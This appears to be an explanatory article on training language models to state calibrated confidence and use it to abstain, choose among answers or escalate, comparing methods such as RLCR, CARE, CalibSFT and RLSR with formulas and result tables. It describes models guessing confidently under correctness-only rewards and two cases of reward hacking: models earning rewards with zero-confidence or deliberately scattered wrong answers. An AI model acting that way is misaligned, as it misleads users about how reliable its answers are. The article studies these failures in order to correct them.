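# Using trained confidence to abstain, choose among answers and escalate

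## What trained confidence is and how its usefulness is measured

Stated confidence is a language model's written estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. Suppose a user asks in which year the Danish astronomer Ole Rømer announced that light takes time to travel, and the model writes "1676" with a confidence of 0.7. The year is right, but the software handling the reply cannot check it. The software can use the confidence to make three kinds of decision. It can compare 0.7 with a threshold and either show the answer or reply that it does not know. If it has drawn several answers, some of them 1676 and some 1675, it can weight each by its confidence before choosing one. Or, if 0.7 is too low for the purpose, it can escalate by passing the question to a stronger model, a person or a search tool.

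A model's confidence can help decide when to abstain, which answer to choose and when to escalate only if it carries information about whether the model is right. In many models it carries very little. Researchers have therefore started to train confidence with a reward or loss that depends on how well it matched the outcome, and the result is called trained confidence. Confidence can improve on some measures without leading to better decisions, so it matters a lot which property is measured.

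### Why correctness-only training rewards guessing

Developers usually teach models to reason through reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answers that received higher rewards. In the standard version, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. Papers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR); a plainer name is "correctness-only training".

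Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise treats a lucky guess the same as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" the same as a mistake. If the model has a 5% chance of being right, guessing gets an average reward of 0.05 and "I don't know" gets 0, so guessing is the better choice however small the chance. The reward also ignores any confidence the model states, so nothing in training makes that confidence more accurate.

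Some leading models of autumn 2026 still guess often, whatever rewards their developers used. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures the rate of guessing on a test of factual recall by counting wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the firm's results page for the same test, lists 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

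### A reward that includes the confidence

Damani and colleagues change the reward by one term. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), pays

reward = 1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²

where q is the stated confidence and 1[correct] equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 article on verifying weather forecasts. Two confidence levels are enough to show how the reward behaves.

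| Stated confidence q | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 |

Raising confidence from 0.3 to 0.9 increases the reward by 0.48 if the answer is right and reduces it by 0.72 if the answer is wrong. This increases the expected reward only if the answer has a better than 60% chance of being right, and 60% is halfway between the two levels. For any two confidence levels, the one nearer the true probability has the higher expected reward.

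A scoring rule with this property, whose expected score is best when the stated probability is the true one, is a *proper scoring rule*. The algebra for the Brier score is short. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected squared gap between q and the outcome is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Subtracting that from p, the expected value of the correctness term, leaves

expected reward = p² − (q − p)².

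For a given answer, the best confidence to state, q, equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the best answer to give is the one most likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues prove both statements. The second needs proof because a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Under RLCR, the reward for doing so is exactly 0, which is less than the expected reward for any answer that has some chance of being correct and is given with confidence q = p. The proof extends to every bounded proper scoring rule if the bonus for a correct answer is large enough, but not to the logarithmic score, whose penalties have no upper limit.

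The theorem describes where the reward has its maximum. How close a real model gets in a limited training run is an empirical matter.

### What the training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each training question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both necessary paragraphs, a third included only one, and the rest included neither, so the model often lacked the information it needed to answer. It had to write its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and its confidence in it. For comparison, they trained the same starting model only for correctness and asked for its confidence afterwards.

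The main result concerns calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In a calibrated model, answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. On HotpotQA, the ECE was 0.03 for RLCR and 0.37 for correctness-only training, while accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%.

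A model that gave 100% confidence for every answer and was right 63% of the time would have an ECE and a Brier score of exactly 0.37. The experiment found the same scores for the correctness-only model, so its confidence was about as useful as marking every answer 100%.

The pattern was the same on six datasets not used in training, which covered trivia, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science. Correctness-only training gave an average accuracy of 53.9% and an ECE of 0.46, again what a model would score if it were almost always certain. Its calibration was worse than that of the starting model, which had an ECE of 0.40. RLCR had an accuracy of 56.2% and cut the ECE to 0.21, less than half that of correctness-only training. Its confidence and accuracy still differed by about 21 percentage points on average, and Damani and colleagues say that calibration on unfamiliar material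 still needs work.

Most of the improvement in calibration comes from the reward rather than from having the model write about its doubts. When the trained model skipped the written analysis, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its output shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Telling the correctness-only model to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

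A second run, on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, cut the ECE on mathematics tests from 0.26 to 0.10 at nearly equal accuracy. In one variant of that run, the researchers fine-tuned the model before the reinforcement learning on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Outside mathematics, this variant had an ECE of 0.18, compared with 0.25 for plain RLCR, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. Calibration figures alone can therefore mislead, because a model can become better calibrated while giving fewer correct answers.

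*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies a proper scoring rule without reinforcement learning, using the squared error as an ordinary fine-tuning loss. When the model is about to write its confidence, it assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 100. The loss is the average of the squared errors these numbers would incur, given whether the answer was right, weighted by the model's probabilities. The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the number nearest the true chance of being correct.

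Training on HotpotQA reduced the ECE on that dataset from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral-8B. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat version of the model in the RLCR experiment, the ECE fell only from 0.63 to 0.42, even though all three models had the same loss and training set. A proper scoring rule rewards calibrated confidence, but some models evidently remain poorly calibrated after training with one.

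### Calibration is different from ranking

A model that is right on 62.1% of questions and gives every answer a confidence of 0.621 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. But because its confidence never varies, it can't help anyone decide which answers to withhold, which of several sampled answers to choose, or which questions to escalate.

Selection requires confidence to *rank* correct answers above wrong ones. The common measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

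The constant model would also achieve most of RLCR's improvement in Brier score, which, unlike ECE, reflects both calibration and ranking. On HotpotQA, the Brier score fell from 0.37 with correctness-only training to 0.21 with RLCR. A model that gave its average accuracy, 0.621, as its confidence on every question would score 0.621 × 0.379, or about 0.235, without distinguishing between questions. RLCR improves on that by between 0.02 and 0.03.

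Damani and colleagues also tested a confidence score that needs no extra training. They averaged the probabilities that the correctness-only model assigned to the tokens (word fragments) of its answer.

| Test set | Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Stated, correctness-only training | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Answer-token probability | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA | Stated, RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 |
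| Six other datasets | Stated, correctness-only training | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets | Answer-token probability | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Six other datasets | Stated, RLCR | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, token probability was badly calibrated but ranked answers slightly better than RLCR, 0.72 against 0.69. It was badly calibrated because the model's reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes it, so the probabilities are close to 1. The small differences between them can still separate good answers from bad. On the six other datasets, RLCR ranked answers better, 0.68 against 0.60. In the run trained on mathematics, RLCR did better even on mathematics questions, 0.67 against 0.52. Each comparison is between two models ranking their own, different answers, so a gap of 0.03 is weak evidence that one method ranks better. The evidence for using trained confidence to rank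 answers is strongest on unfamiliar questions and in mathematics. On factual questions of the kind the model trained on, token probability did as well and needs no confidence training.

### Measuring a system that may decline to answer

AUROC summarises ranking over all pairs of answers, but someone running a system usually wants to know how many questions it can answer and how many of those answers will be wrong. *Coverage* is the share of questions the system answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers.

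The table below lists ten hypothetical answers from highest to lowest confidence. Each row shows what happens if the system sets its threshold at that row's confidence and releases every answer at or above it.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Errors released | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.90 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.85 | right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.80 | wrong | 40% | 1 | 25% |
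| 0.70 | right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.55 | right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 0.45 | wrong | 70% | 2 | 29% |
| 0.35 | right | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.25 | wrong | 90% | 3 | 33% |
| 0.20 | wrong | 100% | 4 | 40% |

With a threshold of 0.55, the system answers six of the ten questions and gets one of the six wrong. If it answered all ten, it would get four wrong.

*Coverage at risk*, written C@r, is the largest coverage at which selective risk is at most r percent, where r is the error rate the operator will tolerate. Here C@10 is 30%, because the fourth answer raises the risk to 25%. C@20 is 60%, because the next two answers are correct and bring the risk back below 20%.

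*AURC*, the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage, summarizes performance across all thresholds, and lower is better. For a finite list, it is the average of the last column, about 0.19 here. A perfect ranking of the same ten answers, with all six correct ones on top, would give about 0.11. This is still above zero because coverage beyond 60% includes wrong answers. Two models with different accuracy can therefore differ in AURC even if both rank their own answers perfectly.

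A constant confidence of 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated on this list, but the system could then only answer all ten questions or none, so its C@20 would be zero. Breaking the ties at random would give an average selective risk of 40% at every coverage and an expected AURC of 0.40.

Halving every confidence in the table preserves the order, so AUROC, AURC and C@r don't change, but average confidence drops to 0.30 against an accuracy of 60%. An operator who had fixed the threshold at 0.55 beforehand would release no answers, because the highest confidence is now 0.475. Ranking determines the available trade-offs between coverage and risk, and calibration matters when someone has to choose a threshold without labelled answers to tune it on.

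C@r in particular needs a large test set. If the fifth answer in the table had been wrong, C@20 would have dropped from 60% to 30%. C@r also depends on a threshold chosen with knowledge of which answers were wrong, so the same threshold may let through more errors on the next batch of questions.

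## Why calibrated confidence can still rank answers poorly

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gives its 400 most confident answers the same confidence, 0.9. Of these 400, 24 (6%) are wrong, and the other 600 have a higher error rate. An operator who tolerates at most 5% errors can't release any answers, because a threshold above 0.9 lets none through and a threshold of 0.9 or lower lets through too many wrong ones. Coverage at 5% risk (C@5) is therefore zero. Releasing a random selection of the 400 doesn't help, because on average 6% of those would be wrong too.

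Now suppose the model gives the same answers but splits the 400 into two groups. It states 0.97 for 200 of them, of which 4 are wrong (2%), and 0.9 for the other 200, of which 20 are wrong (10%). The operator can release the first group, so C@5 is 20%.

Such a change barely affects the Brier score. Stating the average accuracy, 0.94, for all 400 answers gives an expected Brier score of 0.0564, while stating 0.98 for one group and 0.90 for the other gives 0.0548. Both are perfectly calibrated. A reward that includes the Brier score therefore improves by only 0.0016 per answer when the confidences separate the two groups, even though that separation determines whether the operator can release 200 answers or none.

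Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a model that was well calibrated but ranked its answers poorly. It was trained with DCPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards both right answers and calibrated confidence. On the reading comprehension test DROP, the model was right 83% of the time and its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.02, but its AUROC was 0.59, not far above chance. Its confidence scores clustered around its average accuracy and did little to distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

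### Ties in real models

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much coverage is lost when answers tie in confidence. They ran Damani and colleagues' published models on 1,000 problems from Big-Math-Digits, a math dataset with numerical answers. When several answers had the same confidence, they released all of them or none.

The correctness-only model used just four confidence values across the whole set. With any of the four as the threshold, 33.8% to 35.7% of the released answers were wrong. RLCR did better but still wrote only round numbers such as 0.8 and 0.9. The last column below is for CARE, the training method Rodriguez and Rohrbach propose.

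| Tolerated error rate | Coverage, correctness-only | Coverage, RLCR | Coverage, CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0.1% | 34.5% |
| 10% | 0% | 0.1% | 58.4% |
| 15% | 0% | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| 20% | 0% | 68.3% | 85.0% |
| 25% | 0% | 81.4% | 94.8% |
| 30% | 0% | 97.6% | 100% |

RLCR's coverage jumps from almost nothing to 68.3% when the tolerated error rate rises from 15% to 20%. Large groups of answers with the same confidence produce jumps like this. An operator using RLCR has only a few usable thresholds, and on this test none of them meets a tolerance below about 15%.

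### Rewarding an answer by its place among others

RLCR scores the confidence in each answer against that answer's outcome. CARE (Cross-question Abstention Reward Estimation) also compares it with the confidence in other answers.

1. The model writes 32 answers, each with a confidence, to each of 12 questions. CARE pools these 384 results and sorts them by confidence.
2. For each of seven tolerated error rates (0, 1, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25%), it finds the threshold that releases the most answers from the pool without exceeding that rate.
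3. It rewards right answers above the threshold and wrong answers below it, and penalizes the opposite placements.
4. It averages over the seven error rates and adds the result to the other rewards.

With c for the confidence, τ for the threshold, and y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward in the third step is

coverage reward = (2y − 1) · sign(c − τ) · (c − τ)².

At a threshold of 0.5, a right answer with confidence 0.7 receives a reward of 0.04, and one with confidence 0.3 receives a penalty of 0.04. Whether an answer is rewarded can also depend on the tolerated error rate. For example, a wrong answer with confidence 0.7 is rewarded under a strict tolerance with a threshold of 0.9 but penalized under a looser one with a threshold of 0.5.

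Two further rewards encourage the model to use many different confidence values. One divides the scale into 100 bins and is larger for confidence in bins that few answers in the pool occupy. The other is larger when fewer answers lie within 0.01 of the same value. The full reward also includes the usual reward for correct answers and a small Brier term. Rodriguez and Rohrbach warn that too much weight on the coverage reward can teach the model to give terrible answers with a confidence of zero.

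The coverage reward alone gives a model no reason to make fine distinctions in confidence. If the threshold is fixed, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of (2p − 1) times a quantity that grows with its confidence c. The best confidence is then 1 for any p above one half and 0 for any p below it, so answers with a 60% and a 95% chance of being right would both get 1. The two diversity rewards keep confidence values from clustering near 0 and 1. When the values have to spread out, the total coverage reward is highest if the answers most likely to be right get the highest confidence, so the answers are ranked correctly.

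This interpretation fits the experiments in which Rodriguez and Rohrbach removed one part of the reward at a time. All versions in the table were trained on mathematics.

| Version | C@5, mathematics | AURC, mathematics | C@5, other subjects | Accuracy, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CARE | 42.4% | 0.125 | 15.9% | 53.6% |
| Without the Brier term | 40.3% | 0.121 | 16.1% | 56.5% |
| Without the reward for unique values | 30.2% | 0.132 | 18.5% | 59.7% |
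| Without the reward for rarely used bins | 20.1% | 0.147 | 13.7% | 60.2% |
| Without the coverage rewards | 16.3% | 0.193 | 4.6% | 55.7% |
| RLCR | 0.8% | 0.193 | 4.9% | 56.6% |

The version without coverage rewards is essentially RLCR with more varied confidence. Its C@5 on mathematics is 16.3% against RLCR's 0.8%, but both have an AURC of 0.193 (lower is better). More varied confidence can therefore raise coverage at a strict tolerance without improving the overall ranking. Adding the coverage rewards improves AURC.

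Diversity also has a price outside mathematics. Accuracy there was 53.6% with both diversity rewards and about 60% with either one removed.

The pool of answers has to be large enough to locate a threshold and recent enough to describe the current model. C@5 on mathematics was zero with a pool of 32 answers to a single question. It was also zero with pools of 5,000 or 10,000 answers, which included answers from earlier stages of training. A pool of 2,304 current answers gave 28.7%, compared with 42.4% from the pool of 384, although AURC was nearly the same at 0.133 and 0.125. C@5 evidently varies a lot between runs with similar overall ranking.

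### What CARE gained

Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the model used in the RLCR experiments, one on mathematics and the other on HotpotQA. They tested each version on its training subject and on unfamiliar benchmarks. Each cell lists the RLCR figure first and the CARE figure second.

| Training → test | C@5 | AURC | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics → mathematics | 0.8% → 42.4% | 0.193 → 0.125 | 0.68 → 0.84 | 73.1% → 73.1% |
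| Mathematics → other subjects | 4.9% → 15.9% | 0.387 → 0.377 | 0.62 → 0.67 | 56.6% → 53.6% |
| HotpotQA → HotpotQA | 34.7% → 74.7% | 0.061 → 0.044 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 86.1% → 87.6% |
| HotpotQA → other benchmarks | 12.3% → 23.6% | 0.366 → 0.332 | 0.68 → 0.71 | 56.2% → 58.0% |

The mathematics result is the most convincing, because accuracy was identical and every measure of ranking improved by a lot. A separately trained classifier reached a C@5 of 33.6% there. On HotpotQA, C@5 more than doubled while AUROC rose by only 0.02, because a modest improvement near the top of the list brought a large group of answers under the 5% limit. At a tolerance of 10%, coverage was much closer, at 87.5% for RLCR and 93.5% for CARE.

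The gains are smaller on unfamiliar questions, and CARE isn't always the best method. BC-Beta, a variant of RLCR that gives extra weight to very strict and very loose tolerances, had a better AURC than CARE after training on HotpotQA (0.305 against 0.332). It also answered more of those questions correctly (63.4% against 58.0%), and higher accuracy by itself improves AURC.

The HotpotQA accuracies in the table are far above the 62% that the RLCR paper reports for RLCR. Rodriguez and Rohrbach report 86.1% for the RLCR checkpoint that Damani and colleagues released, so the difference must come from the test questions or, more likely, the marking. Rodriguez and Rohrbach used a language model to judge whether an answer agreed with the reference. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) follow the RLCR paper's evaluation protocol in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, and count a HotpotQA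 answer as right only if it matches the reference string exactly. By that standard, "Ole Christensen Rømer" is wrong when the reference is "Ole Rømer". The protocol also includes two HotpotQA test sets, one of which leaves out necessary paragraphs, so the choice of questions may contribute. Coverage on HotpotQA isn't comparable between papers that mark it differently.

CARE ranked answers better than RLCR but was worse calibrated on familiar subjects. CARE's confidence needn't equal a probability, so Rodriguez and Rohrbach first rescaled each method's confidence with a two-parameter curve that keeps the answers in the same order. CARE's ECE was then 0.125 on mathematics and 0.080 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.087 and 0.019 for RLCR. On unfamiliar questions, CARE was calibrated as well as RLCR or better.

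A second model gave more mixed results. Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained Gemma 4 E2B, a Google model with 2.3 billion effective parameters, and averaged two runs. When the model was trained on HotpotQA, its C@5 on that dataset was zero with RLCR and 58.2% with CARE. On mathematics, C@5 was zero with RLCR and only 0.7% with CARE, far below the 42.4% found with Qwen. C@10 on mathematics was zero with RLCR and 37.7% with CARE. RLCR had the higher C@r in two of the tests on unfamiliar questions. Its C@10 after training on mathematics was 33.1%, against 26.2% for CARE, and its C@5 after training on HotpotQA was 7.8%, against 5.0%. CARE had the better AURC in both cases. Rodriguez and Rohrbach give no confidence intervals, and differences of a few percentage points in C@r are too small to show which method is better.

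### Why training leaves so few values

Wang and colleagues propose that the poor ranking originates in the model before any confidence training. They sampled ten answers to each training question from three open models: Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a confidence below 0.5. Most confidence scores were concentrated at a few high values, for wrong answers as well as right ones.

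Reinforcement learning adjusts a model only on the basis of what the model itself writes. If it hardly ever writes 0.3, it hardly ever receives a reward showing that 0.3 would have been better than 0.9. Wang and colleagues turn this into a bound. Consider one answer and a list of possible confidence values. The model writes value number i with probability πᵢ, which depends on an internal score called a logit. Let uᵢ be the expected calibration reward for writing that value, J the average of these rewards weighted by the probabilities, and Δ the difference between the best and worst uᵢ. The gradient, which sets how strongly training pushes the logit up or down, is

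gradient for value i = πᵢ(uᵢ − J), and its size is at most πᵢΔ.

The gradient on a confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model already writes that value. If one value has probability 1 − ε, with ε small, the sizes of all the gradients add up to at most 2εΔ, so even the dominant value barely moves.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and a model writes its confidence as 0.9 with probability 0.99 and as 0.3 with probability 0.01. The expected rewards are −0.57 for 0.9 and −0.21 for 0.3, so 0.3 is better, but the gradient for 0.3 is only about 0.0036. If the model wrote the two values equally often, the gradient would be 0.09, or about 25 times as large. Sampling several answers helps little, because the chance that at least one of eight samples contains 0.3 is about 8%.

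A second bound gives the price of staying in such a state. If m is the probability that the stated confidence lies within a distance δ of the true probability p, then

expected Brier score ≥ p(1 − p) + δ²(1 − m).

The first term is unavoidable. The second is the penalty for rarely naming a value near the truth, and it equals 0.038 when p = 0.3, δ = 0.2 and m = 0.05.

The gradient bound limits how fast confidence can change, so a long enough training run could still recover from a bad start. The bound also treats the probabilities for one answer in isolation, but a real network shares its weights across questions, so learning from one question can shift confidence on another. The same formula applies to ConfTuner, the fine-tuning method of Li and colleagues, because its loss uses the same weighting. This might help explain why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed so poorly calibrated after that training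 while two other models improved greatly.

Wang and colleagues looked for this effect in training runs of Qwen3-8B with RLCR and two related methods, CoCA and DCPO. Calibration improved, with ECE falling from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but ranking got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. Across eight answers to the same question, the models used an average of about five or fewer different confidence values.

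The finished models don't show the same decline in ranking. On mathematics tests, AUROC rose from 0.72 for the starting model to 0.82 after RLCR, and on unfamiliar subjects it rose from 0.66 to 0.69. One possible reason for the difference is that these runs keep only questions the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, which removes the easy and hopeless questions that are simplest to rank. RLCR does improve ranking, so the evidence supports only the narrower claim that a concentrated start keeps the ranking from becoming as good as it could.

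### Starting from a wider spread

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The starting model answers each training question 50 times. Each answer then gets a target confidence that mixes the success rate q on that question with the correctness y of the individual answer:

target = 0.5q + 0.5y.

If the model solves a question in 30 of 50 attempts, q is 0.6. Right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The average target over all 50 attempts is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, which equals q. Wang and colleagues prove that this holds in expectation, so under any strictly proper scoring rule the best single confidence for the question is still the model's true success rate. Giving every answer to a question the target q would also be calibrated, but it wouldn't teach the model which of its answers to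 that question are right. With equal weights, no wrong answer gets a higher target than a right one, even across questions.

The model solves many questions either every time or never, so 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues therefore draw 349 examples for each of 100 target values. This changes the mix of answers, so the proof no longer applies exactly to the data. The model learns to write the target confidence on all examples, but learns to imitate the reasoning only when the answer is right.

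CalibSFT alone can also improve calibration while worsening ranking. On unfamiliar subjects, it cut ECE from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. The benefit to ranking appeared after reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues tried CalibSFT with five methods that reward confidence, and each pair of figures below shows the result without CalibSFT, then with it.

| Reinforcement learning method | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other subjects | Coverage at 10% errors, mathematics |
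|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.69 → 0.71 | 31% → 63% |
| ReDoubt | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.70 → 0.74 | 29% → 66% |
| CoCA | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0% → 52% |
| DCPO | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.68 → 0.73 | 2% → 33% |
| C3RL | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.62 → 0.63 | 0% → 49% |

AUROC rose in all ten comparisons, and accuracy also rose slightly. Repeating the RLCR comparison with three random seeds gave standard deviations below 0.01, so the gains for RLCR are unlikely to be due to chance. The better confidence also let the model answer more questions itself in a test of routing to a stronger model.

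The coverage column is stricter than C@10. Wang and colleagues chose each threshold on half of the questions, with a statistical safety margin, and measured coverage on the other half. Coverage depends heavily on which answers are ranked highest. CoCA's AUROC of 0.81 was close to RLCR's, yet none of its answers could be released, while a perfect ranking would have allowed 82%. On other subjects, even with a tolerance of 20%, all five methods had zero coverage without CalibSFT and between 17% and 23% with it. A perfect ranking would have allowed 54.5%.

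On DROP, CalibSFT raised the DCPO model's AUROC from 0.59 to 0.76, but the change would look like a failure if judged only by calibration, because ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.14. Accuracy also fell, from 83% to 80%.

Using more distinct confidence values doesn't necessarily add information. On unfamiliar subjects, CalibSFT raised RLCR's effective number of values (a count that discounts rarely used ones) from 7 to 73, but AUROC rose by only 0.02. Wang and colleagues also trained RLCR with CalibSFT on coarser and finer confidence scales. On mathematics, AUROC was 0.80 with the words "low", "medium" and "high", 0.84 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 0.86 with steps of either 0.05 or 0.01. About twenty values seem to be enough for overall ranking. Strict tolerances may need finer steps among the highest values, where AUROC is a poor guide.

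The approach takes a lot of computation. Sampling 50 answers per question took 147 GPU-hours, compared with 127 for a 200-step RLCR run, though several training methods can use the same answers. Sampling ten answers per question took about 32 GPU-hours.

### Rewarding the ranking directly

Luo and colleagues use AURC itself as the basis of a reward. Their method, RLSR (Reinforcement Learning for Selection Reward), pools 1,536 answers and sorts them by confidence. Each answer gets a weight that grows with its rank. The model gains the weight if the answer is right and loses it if the answer is wrong. For a pool of N answers, the weight of the one ranked r-th from the bottom is

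1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1).

With four answers, the weights from lowest to highest confidence are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, so a wrong answer with the highest confidence is penalized about eight times as much as one with the lowest. The weights come from AURC, and the pool's AURC equals the sum of the wrong answers' weights divided by N. Luo and colleagues added the reward for right answers because AURC only penalizes errors and would give the model no incentive to raise its confidence in a right answer.

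In the original experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, RLSR had better AURC than RLCR but worse calibration in all four combinations of training and test subject. The re-run by Rodriguez and Rohrbach reversed the order every time.

| Training → test | RLCR, Luo and colleagues | RLSR, Luo and colleagues | RLCR, Rodriguez and Rohrbach | RLSR, Rodriguez and Rohrbach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA → HotpotQA | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
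| HotpotQA → other benchmarks | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Mathematics → mathematics | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Mathematics → other subjects | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

Marking and test questions account for much of the difference in level on HotpotQA. They don't readily explain why the order flips in mathematics too, but differences in training could. Luo and colleagues trained only a very small set of added weights (rank-1 LoRA) for every method, including RLCR. Rodriguez and Rohrbach retrained all the weights for RLSR, at the learning rate they used for other methods, and took RLCR from its developers' checkpoints. So each team tested a rival method under conditions its developers hadn't chosen. We won't know whether RLSR ranks better than RLCR until someone tunes both in the same set-up.

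Ties may also have hurt RLSR in the re-run, where its C@5 was zero on both mathematics and HotpotQA. Its reward has no term that makes the model use varied confidence values. Rodriguez and Rohrbach also got a C@5 of zero on both for ORCE, another method that rewards ranking, but they had changed it considerably by transferring only its reward, without the separate confidence model that the original trains.

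Luo and colleagues also tested their HotpotQA-trained models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with a target accuracy of 75%. They set the threshold on 1,272 questions and applied it to 1,273 others. RLSR answered 3.0% of these, with 30 of 38 answers right (78.9%), while RLCR answered 1.4%, with 13 of 18 right (72.2%). Both methods clearly had low coverage, but the results are weak evidence about which is safer, because one more right answer would have put RLCR above the target.

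### Reading confidence without the written number

A model that writes "0.9" has also assigned some probability to 0.8 and 0.7, but the written number omits this information. Wang and colleagues recovered it by taking the model's probabilities for the ten possible digits after "0." and computing the average confidence they imply. This average is continuous and rarely ties, so it can separate answers that share a written value. For RLCR, it raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.84 on mathematics and by less than 0.01 on other subjects. The gains with CalibSFT were about as small. The method needs no further training, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities and can't supply knowledge about correctness that the model lacks.

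In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) observed that an RLCR-trained model often gave different confidence to responses with the same meaning. Their method, CSR (Calibration with Semantic Reward), replaces the model's stated confidence with one derived from agreement among 16 sampled answers. A language model groups the answers by meaning, and the confidence is e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the group sizes, a measure of how scattered the answers are. If all 16 agree, the confidence is 1. If they split 12 to 4 between two meanings, it is 0.57, and if all 16 differ, it is 1/16.

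Agreement is informative only if wrong answers tend to disagree with one another. CSR trains for this by rewarding right answers for agreeing with the other samples and wrong answers for disagreeing with them, along with the usual correctness reward. Without the correctness reward, accuracy on HotpotQA fell to about 3%, since a model can earn the agreement reward by giving scattered wrong answers.

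Yu and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA questions without the supporting paragraphs and tested them on four question-answering datasets. The average AUROCs were as follows.

| Model | Untrained, agreement | CSR, agreement | RLCR, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The gap between CSR and RLCR is large, but the two were scored differently. Yu and colleagues scored RLCR on a single answer per question. For CSR they used 16 answers, and for AUROC they counted a question as correct if at least half of them were right. The comparison with the untrained model is fairer because both use the same kind of confidence, and it shows a gain of 0.06 to 0.09. CSR also beat the untrained model on selective prediction, averaged over the four datasets, for all three models.

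Sampling 16 short answers used no more tokens than one RLCR response with its reasoning and analysis. The extra computation comes from comparing the answers, which takes 120 judgments per question. Replacing the judge with a simple word-overlap measure lowered the average AUROC by 0.02 to 0.06, with the largest drops on a dataset whose answers are full sentences. Agreement also produces ties, because every question on which all 16 samples agree gets a confidence of exactly 1, even when the model repeats the same mistake.

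## Training the model to abstain, or training a separate checker

A system doesn't have to state its confidence to decide whether to answer. Developers can train the model to write "I don't know" when an answer is too likely to be wrong. They can also leave the model unchanged and train a separate checker to estimate whether each answer is right.

### Why a model ignored the threshold in its prompt

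Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted one model to serve users with different tolerances for error. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems. In each prompt, they told the model to answer only if its confidence was above a threshold t, drawn at random between 0 and 1 each time. A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −t/(1 − t), so answering raised the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded t.

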